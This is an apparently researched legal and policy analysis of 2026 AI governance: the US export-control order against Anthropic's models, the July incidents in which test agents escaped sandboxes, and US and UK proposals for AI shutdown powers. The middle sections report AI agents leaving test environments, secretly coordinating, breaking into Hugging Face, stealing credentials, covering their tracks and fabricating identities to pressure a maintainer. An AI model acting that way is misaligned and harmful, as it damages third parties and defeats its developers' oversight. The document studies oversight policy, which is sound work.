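The order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries that lost access, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with the United States. Axios reported that the loss had hampered some allies' cyber capabilities. The partial release of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations, so foreign members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme had to wait longer.

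The News International also reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. Intelligence agencies rarely change suppliers within a week, so the order probably strengthened a policy they already had.

The European Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, wrote that Europe could not settle for being an open market that depends on technology others design, finance and control. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) collected this and similar reactions from across Europe, including Britain.

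European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wanted an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in general-purpose AI models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build competitors to Mythos and proposed contracts for access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. His plan would depend mostly on the threats, because a contract with Anthropic does not protect a customer from an American export control.

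### The law behind the letter

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues under it. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. The bureau sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022, requiring licences to export certain chips to China and Russia, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts. These letters have usually concerned particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the power as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

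Lutnick cited two provisions. The first is a regulation on military intelligence, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets the bureau notify a company individually that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The bureau can do this without a declared emergency, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons or hear the company first. Officials must presume that any licence application will be denied, so Anthropic's realistic way to get the models back online was to persuade Lutnick to withdraw the letter.

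The regulation concerns about ten countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this mismatch odd. The government could answer that the regulation also covers diversion, and that a Chinese officer can log in from Canada under a false name. That risk would justify an order reaching well beyond China, but it is a less convincing reason to bar Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company knows. It is also hard to describe all foreign use of a model as "specific exports". Lutnick also did not explain which military intelligence use he had in mind. The regulation defines that term in terms of military equipment, such as developing or maintaining it for an intelligence unit.

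The second provision, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows the government to impose interim controls, including by telling one person that they need a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Section 4817 applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. The word "interim" suggests that Congress expected some controls before full regulations, but the text still ties those controls to technology that has been through the process. The government had not publicly put Fable 5 through it. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether the department had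 followed this process and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability, when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, and what it would take to lift the order. They requested answers by 26 June.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Even a perfectly worded letter can control only exports, and a model used over the internet stays on its developer's servers. Rozenshtein identifies three things the government might have been trying to control.

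One candidate is the model's weights, which are technology in the plainest sense, but ordinary users never receive them. Another is the model's output. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might count. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter named two models but no particular kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help produce.

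The letter restricted access itself, where the law is least favourable to the government. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the rule on deemed exports requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code.

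The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with its models. If enough answers let a competitor copy a model's abilities, selling access starts to resemble handing over the technology. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on deemed exports still excludes that version. This answer is strong for everyday users but weaker for an organisation that sends a model millions of questions to copy it.

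Some export lawyers find the government's position more natural. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that export controls have always reached intangible technology, and that a frontier model with civilian and military uses is exactly what they exist to govern. That supports controlling the model, but it does not settle whether answering a question counts as exporting the model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law fell short, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers.

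A free speech argument would probably have helped Anthropic less. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. But Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the government can usually control private commercial software without a serious First Amendment problem.

Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, which probably left the court little reason to decide whether access to the models is an export.

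### What an emergency declaration would have added

The obvious alternative was IEEPA, the emergency law on which President Trump had based his tariffs.

| | "Is informed" letter | Order under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | No | Yes |
| What officials must find | Unacceptable risk that an item reaches military intelligence in listed countries | Unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or substantially from abroad |
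| Publication | None required | Declaration in the Federal Register |
| Expiry | None | Emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it |
| What it reaches | Exports and releases of technology to foreign nationals | Transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest |

The president might not have needed to declare a new emergency. Executive Order 14110 relied on the existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks to propose that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models. Another standing emergency covers information and communications technology, but the Harvard Law Review essay points out that it was designed for imports and for particular foreign adversaries, so it would be a poor basis for an order against all foreign users of an American product.

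Using IEEPA would have avoided the argument about exports, because it covers transactions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. But IEEPA exempts personal communications, information and "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so a user could argue that the exemption protects them. The government could reply that the Treasury applies the exemption to materials that already exist, whereas a model generates its answer on request. Whether the exemption covers the transfer of weights is also unsettled.

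The Harvard Law Review essay treats IEEPA's exemption for informational materials as a limit that export regulations lack, but this is true of only one of the two provisions Lutnick cited. The military intelligence regulation has no such limit, while the Commerce Department cannot use Section 4817 to control any technology that IEEPA's exemptions describe. Legion Legaltech raised the informational materials argument in its complaint. If it had won on that point, the department could still have relied on the military intelligence regulation.

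IEEPA gives the government little direct power over a company's American users, because their subscriptions normally involve no foreign interest. But an IEEPA order against foreigners could still cut off Americans, as the June withdrawal did even though Lutnick's letter applied only to foreign nationals. This would happen to any company that cannot tell its foreign and American users apart. Developers that checked nationality could keep serving Americans, so an order against foreigners would put less pressure on them.

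American export controls used to depend on IEEPA. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime controls in 1949 and gave export control laws expiry dates. When the last of these laws lapsed in 2001, the president kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking IEEPA. The 2018 Act replaced that arrangement with a permanent law. Between 2001 and 2018, a letter like Lutnick's would have depended on an emergency that the president had to renew every year. These renewals were routine, so the Act removed only a weak check, but it meant that nobody had to declare an emergency in June 2026.

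### Acting quickly and the missing process

Hoefer gives the best argument for moving fast, which is that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. Officials who wait for proof that a model gives attackers something new may get it too late. A public rulemaking would also have revealed the suspected weakness to anyone who might exploit it. And an order that turns out to be mistaken can be reversed, as this one was, though customers lose access in the meantime.

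This argument is strongest when the model offers attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, a government controls a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, which would lead to few controls. Under the second, having a sensitive capability is enough, which could cover nearly every frontier model. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order was hard to justify on the first approach. It doesn't fit the second any better, because Fable 5 had essentially the same capabilities when Lutnick lifted the order. Its filter, Anthropic's promises and the government's assessment of the risk had changed.

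Rozenshtein mainly objects to the lack of rules. He considers the order's legal basis plausible, more so than that of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. But he says the government can switch frontier models on and off with no standards for doing so, and that it used this power here on disputed facts while already in conflict with the company. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models that independent assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to write such a framework if Washington wants to treat models as national security assets.

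The government published no reasons, so nobody outside the talks could rule out retaliation. It reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. But officials' worry about powerful models extended beyond one company. That month they also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, though this was a request rather than an order backed by criminal penalties like the one Anthropic received.

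Congress could let the Commerce Department act within hours and still require it to give reasons, hear the company, and renew the order after a few weeks or let it lapse. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the main developers, and a June executive order had just set up a voluntary framework for such tests. But there was no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

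On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for that standard in a letter that Spencer Fane describes. They also asked which agencies decide, how a company can challenge a restriction, and how officials will avoid driving customers and allies towards Chinese models. They gave the administration 30 days to reply.

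## The US response after AI agents escaped test environments in 2026

Eight days after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June order against Anthropic, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet, which they were not supposed to be able to reach. Within a week they had broken into another company's computers. Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute soon reported escapes from their own tests. President Trump did not declare an emergency in response, and there is no sign that his administration used a compulsory power against any developer.

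### The escapes

Developers test their models' hacking ability by giving them practice targets in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off from real systems. They often turn off some safeguards first to see the full extent of that ability. The models in these incidents therefore had fewer restraints than the versions customers use.

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found and stopped an intruder in its systems. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose model the agent used. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never planned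 to release.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company's agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. The agents had taken credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and had accessed accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

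OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack, according to an outside investigation that Perez cites.

OpenAI also missed some warnings. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service and took it offline. It resumed its hacking tests two days later.

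Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

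Anthropic found all three incidents on 23 and 24 July, told the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Meta also reported a testing incident, and Anthropic later added a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the institute found no real-world harm; one agent had invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

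Companies disclosed further escapes weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

### What the government did

On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed on the OpenAI incident and was monitoring it (CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue* reported that the response was still limited two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, both blamed the president's closeness to the technology industry, whose companies and executives had given more than $300 million to support him.

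House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to ask for a briefing. They were concerned that OpenAI seemed to have failed to detect the attack as it happened.

Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the White House was working privately with companies on unpublished safety measures. Lawmakers called the approach "ad-hoc". At a security conference that week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration had tried to keep its June executive order on AI from being regulatory (CyberScoop, 2026).

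Presidents have to publish emergency declarations, so one would have been noticed. Officials might have sent a company an unpublished letter or demand for information, but OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned no government order in the announcements listing the steps they were taking.

### Why the existing powers fitted badly

Two months before the escapes, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a law that would let the president make developers submit models for testing. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Communications Act of 1934, and thought the Defense Production Act (DPA) an unlikely basis. Most of these laws are also a poor fit for an order to respond to an escape.

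The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, but OpenAI is an American company and was running the tests itself. The standing emergency over foreign cyberattacks is also limited to threats from abroad.

Lutnick could have sent OpenAI the kind of letter he had sent Anthropic in June, but it would have achieved little. An export control limits who can use a model, and the danger in July came from the models' own actions. The prototype had no outside users to cut off. A letter might have barred OpenAI's own foreign engineers from working on the prototype, which could have slowed the investigation.

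Title I of the DPA is for getting companies to supply things. Officials could have tried to use it to make OpenAI lend its models or staff to Hugging Face, but OpenAI was already helping. An order to stop testing would be hard to present as supplying something for the national defense.

The power to collect information under section 705 of the DPA fits best. Officials could have used it to require every large developer to search its records for similar escapes and report them. The Biden administration had relied on the same power for its 2023 order on safety tests. Ball and Frazier think the power is meant for finding weak points in supply chains, and doubt that the government could use it to make a company hand over a model. A request for incident records is easier to defend, because the armed forces use several of these developers' products and need to know whether they are secure.

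Section 705 comes close to being a power that was needed but left unused. The legal conditions for using it were arguably met, and a demand for information in late July might have revealed the escapes that companies disclosed months later. A demand would have gained little from Anthropic, which searched its own records within two days, and the committee members who wanted answers asked OpenAI directly. There is no record of anyone responsible for dealing with the problem asking the administration to use section 705, and it would not have allowed officials to stop a test.

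Prosecutors did not need emergency powers to use criminal law. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their agents to attack only practice targets. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to use that law, Federal Trade Commission rules or new legislation against the companies, and that existing law gave no clear answer.

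The Homeland Security Act's "significant incident" provision can release money and technical help for defenders but gives officials no control over a developer. A president who ordered OpenAI to switch off its agents without citing a statute would have had to rely on the kind of argument the Supreme Court rejected in the steel seizure case against Truman.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration relied instead on a voluntary framework it had begun setting up before the escapes. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. Section 3 of the executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

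The first was to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second was to design a framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model they were developing was covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners"
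- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public release. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it did not stop Lutnick from using export control law against Anthropic.

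The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order left the definition to the agencies and provided no new money.

The July incident also exposed a gap in the framework. Government access depends on a planned release, and OpenAI was never going to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have asked officials whether the prototype counted as a covered model, but had no reason to under the order. Early access might not have made testing safer either, since agents also took unauthorised actions in the British government's own tests.

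Another part of the order quickly led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) launched in July for government and industry to share information about software vulnerabilities and fix them. The administration emphasised that Gold Eagle used existing authorities and resources. It may help companies defend themselves against agents like OpenAI's, but it has no role in supervising the tests.

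The administration has not published the framework for covered models, which Reuters reported would apply to only a few models. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners wrote to Trump urging him to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). More than a month later, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

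### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including by making sure that the models "do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). An internal team would check that these controls worked, as would an independent outside auditor. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

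Of the commitments the government has obtained, the promise about hacking responds most directly to the escapes. It covers training as well as use, so unlike the access provisions of Executive Order 14409, it can reach a model that a company never releases. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. They did not agree on a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could choose a lenient auditor.

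### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner describes the administration's arrangements as a "de facto" licensing system. Under ordinary licensing, a company needs permission to act, an authority grants or refuses it by known standards, and a company that acts without it faces a penalty. Executive Order 14409 contains no ban or penalty, and it expressly rules out using section 3 as the basis for either.

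In practice, though, a developer might find it hard to refuse. In June OpenAI protested the government's request to hold back GPT-5.6 but complied, and did not release the model until July. Anthropic got its two models back online after promising the government early access to future ones. Any developer that turned down a request would know that the Commerce Department had recently given Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that order affects companies' compliance with the voluntary framework. Federal contracts also give officials leverage, and Tucker reported that companies were proposing safety ideas partly to keep those contracts.

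Calling this licensing is still too strong in one respect, because a company with a licence can point to it if officials later object. Anthropic had no such protection when the government restricted Fable 5 in June after reportedly approving its release. Developers may therefore bear much of the burden of licensing without the protection, and the public doesn't get the published standards that licensing would normally bring.

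The arrangement is better described as informal preclearance for a few companies. That could change if the unpublished framework includes consequences for companies that do not take part.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as ensuring that developers can throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the sponsors did not write it in response to the escapes.

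The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop the model from running or shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

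The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require a cut-off or a shutdown, as long as it was proportionate. The president would not have to declare an emergency. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the government would have to verify compliance and report to Congress.

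A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed, whereas the maximum fine under Title I of the DPA is $10,000.

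The bill covers four kinds of incident, but only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Leaving that condition aside, the July escape seems to fit at least one of the four.

| Covered incident | OpenAI's July escape |
|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None reported |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage | No deaths, and no sign of damage on that scale |
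| Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Possibly, since investigators found that the agents had tried to cover their tracks |
| Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend | Probably |

The testing exclusion makes the case much harder, because OpenAI could argue that the whole incident took place during a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. The government's argument seems stronger, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The sponsors could avoid the dispute by stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves the test environment. It is also unclear whether an order could cover a prototype that a company doesn't offer to anyone.

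Another weakness is that the Secretary could act only after an incident, even if a serious one was clearly about to happen. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Lawmakers also proposed a bill under which the Commerce Department would accredit auditors of AI companies and create a post to oversee AI security, according to a news report reprinted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

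### New powers or existing law

In September Trump rejected calls for new rules. He promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry" and wrote that the government could look for "BAD" using the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). His officials have repeatedly cited the danger that China will dominate AI (Johnson 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

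The July incident partly supports this position. Hugging Face stopped the attack without any government order, and OpenAI brought in outside investigators and published their findings. The June order against Anthropic is also a reason to be wary of giving officials broader powers, since Lutnick used his existing power without publishing his reasons.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) co-hosted a discussion of the escapes on 24 August. Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director for US law and policy, argued there that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. According to LawAI (2026), Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate, more insight into how companies use models internally, and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

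Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, also of the institute, argue more broadly for what they call "radical optionality". They think governments should avoid overregulating AI now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need later. Their argument depends on the claim that this takes years, so waiting for a crisis would be too late. Events in the summer of 2026 support their argument about legal powers, because officials had no law that clearly let them order a developer to stop a dangerous test.

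Existing civil law is weak here because it works only if a victim notices the harm and is willing to sue. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. Hugging Face responded by working with OpenAI and received its more powerful security tools, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI. A victim may have good business reasons to cooperate, but then no court decides who was at fault.

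A shutdown power alone would not have helped much in July. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion before announcing it, and until 20 July nobody had established whose agents were responsible, so officials would not have known whom to order to stop. Faster reporting would have helped more, but a 15-day deadline like the one in the Kill Switch bill might have been too slow. If it had applied to OpenAI's discovery on 5 July, the company could have waited until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

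In November the administration's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. The group also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The administration has not announced any mandatory reporting. A 2015 law that protects companies when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats will lapse in December unless Congress renews it.

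Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may improve the prospects for a new version of the Kill Switch bill. Trump could still veto it. If it became law in its current form, his Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to use it. Trump told a technology conference in September that the fears about AI were "all a hoax".

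## The United Kingdom debate over a power to shut down AI

British MPs proposed a power to shut down AI systems weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and the government rejected the proposal two months after the escape. Ministers could probably use an existing general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, against a dangerous AI system, but no government has ever used the Act's emergency powers.

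### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Act lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. Section 19 defines an emergency as one of three things:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom or one of its regions
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
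- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security

Damage to human welfare counts only if it involves loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

The list describes effects, so it doesn't matter that Parliament wasn't thinking of AI. An AI system about to black out a city would qualify. One that stole military secrets might not, because the third kind of emergency covers only war and terrorism, and an AI agent acting on its own is not obviously engaged in either.

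The emergency must also have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and the regulations must be urgently needed to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it. They must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if the usual procedure would cause serious delay. The regulations can requisition property, prohibit activities and allow a minister to give orders, so they could require a company to switch off a data centre. They cannot ban strikes or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

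The minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. The government can then make new ones, which also need Parliament's approval. Unlike the American National Emergencies Act, under which Congress has to act to end an emergency, the British Act requires Parliament to act to keep the regulations in force.

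Ministers did not use the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic, although it looked like the obvious occasion for it. They closed businesses and restricted movement in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which allows regulations to control infection. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week to deal with matters the 1984 Act didn't cover, such as bringing retired doctors and nurses back to work.

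Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the virus too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act. The definition in section 19 doesn't require surprise, so this is a weak reading of it. His point works better as an argument about necessity, since a government that can get a new Act through Parliament in a week has less need of emergency regulations. Critics such as Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, thought ministers preferred to avoid the scrutiny that the 2004 Act requires. The timing gives them some support. Urgent regulations under the 1984 Act can last 28 days without a vote, not counting parliamentary breaks. Ministers made the first lockdown regulations for England on 26 March 2020, and the Commons approved them on 4 May.

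Ministers did not need the 2004 Act because the 1984 Act let them do what they wanted. American agencies, by contrast, left a needed power unused when they did not place rated orders for masks in January 2020. There is no equivalent of the 1984 Act for AI, so a minister who wanted to switch off an AI system today would have to rely on the 2004 Act or on whatever Parliament adds to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

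### New clause 12

The bill updates cybersecurity rules from 2018 that apply to essential services such as energy, water and hospitals. It also makes larger data centres essential services, a minister told the Lords in July in a debate published by Westminster Brief. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12, which would add a power to shut down AI. Its eleven other sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent.

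The campaign group ControlAI backed the proposed power. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that a country is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot shut down a threat on its own soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Miotti said the power would help if someone used a British data centre for cyberattacks, or if the government believed a company was developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

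UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the Secretary of State make regulations that create "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system. The clause would not itself create these powers, so a minister who disliked the idea could decline to make the regulations, leaving the government without the powers in an emergency.

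If the regulations existed, a minister could order a shutdown only in an "AI security or operational emergency", which means having reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. something has compromised the security or operation of at least one relevant computer system or network
2. the use or operation of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not the AI acted autonomously
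3. the compromise poses a catastrophic risk

An AI system is "used or deployed" if a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or the providers of essential services, can use it. A risk is catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities.

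### Testing the definition on an incident

Suppose an AI company runs an agent from a data centre in west London. Six electricity companies and 300,000 people in Britain use it. One night, while doing maintenance for one of the companies, the agent gets hold of passwords it should not have and starts changing settings in the control systems of two others. Engineers warn that the changes could cut off two million homes by morning.

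This meets all three parts of the definition. The control systems are compromised, an agent with many British users caused it, and there is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to an essential service. The minister could order the company's agent or the whole data centre to shut down. This would be true even if a criminal had told the agent to do it.

Small changes to the incident give different results. The table also covers the version that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed in the House of Lords.

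| Change to the incident | New clause 12 | Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| The electricity companies' defences keep the agent out | Not covered, since there is no compromise | Not covered |
| The agent copies 50,000 customer records and does nothing else | Probably not covered, since the risk is not catastrophic | Probably not covered |
| The AI company is still testing the agent and has no customers for it | Not covered, since the agent is not "used or deployed" | The minister could shut down the data centre but not order the agent alone to stop |
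| The agent runs from a data centre in Virginia | Probably not covered | Covered on paper, but hard to enforce |
| The agent helps a terrorist design a virus | Not covered, since no computer system is compromised | Not covered |

The third row describes roughly what happened at OpenAI in July, when the most capable of the escaped models was a prototype with no outside users. The row also undermines one of Miotti's arguments, because a company could develop a superintelligent system in Britain without triggering the clause until somebody's computers were compromised.

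The first row is a problem for the Lords version too. Clement-Jones wanted a means to "halt a runaway system before it can compromise" critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. But the minister would have to wait until some system had been compromised, though not necessarily seriously. The Civil Contingencies Act applies when an emergency is "about to occur", so it could be used earlier than the clause written for AI. The Act would also cover the fifth row if an outbreak were imminent.

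### Reports and the High Court

After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have seven days to lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons, and would have to take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The order would not need the approval of either House, and new clause 12 sets no expiry date for it. Parliament would therefore have less control over a shutdown under the clause than under the Civil Contingencies Act.

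The clause's right to apply to the High Court covers enforcement, not the shutdown order itself. Regulations may also let the minister act against someone who seems to be breaking the duties on data centres, including by closing premises or turning off systems. The minister would have to give that operator written notice and tell them about their right to apply to the court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements or order compensation. An operator who wanted to contest the shutdown order would have to seek judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging ministers, in which courts tend to defer on national security.

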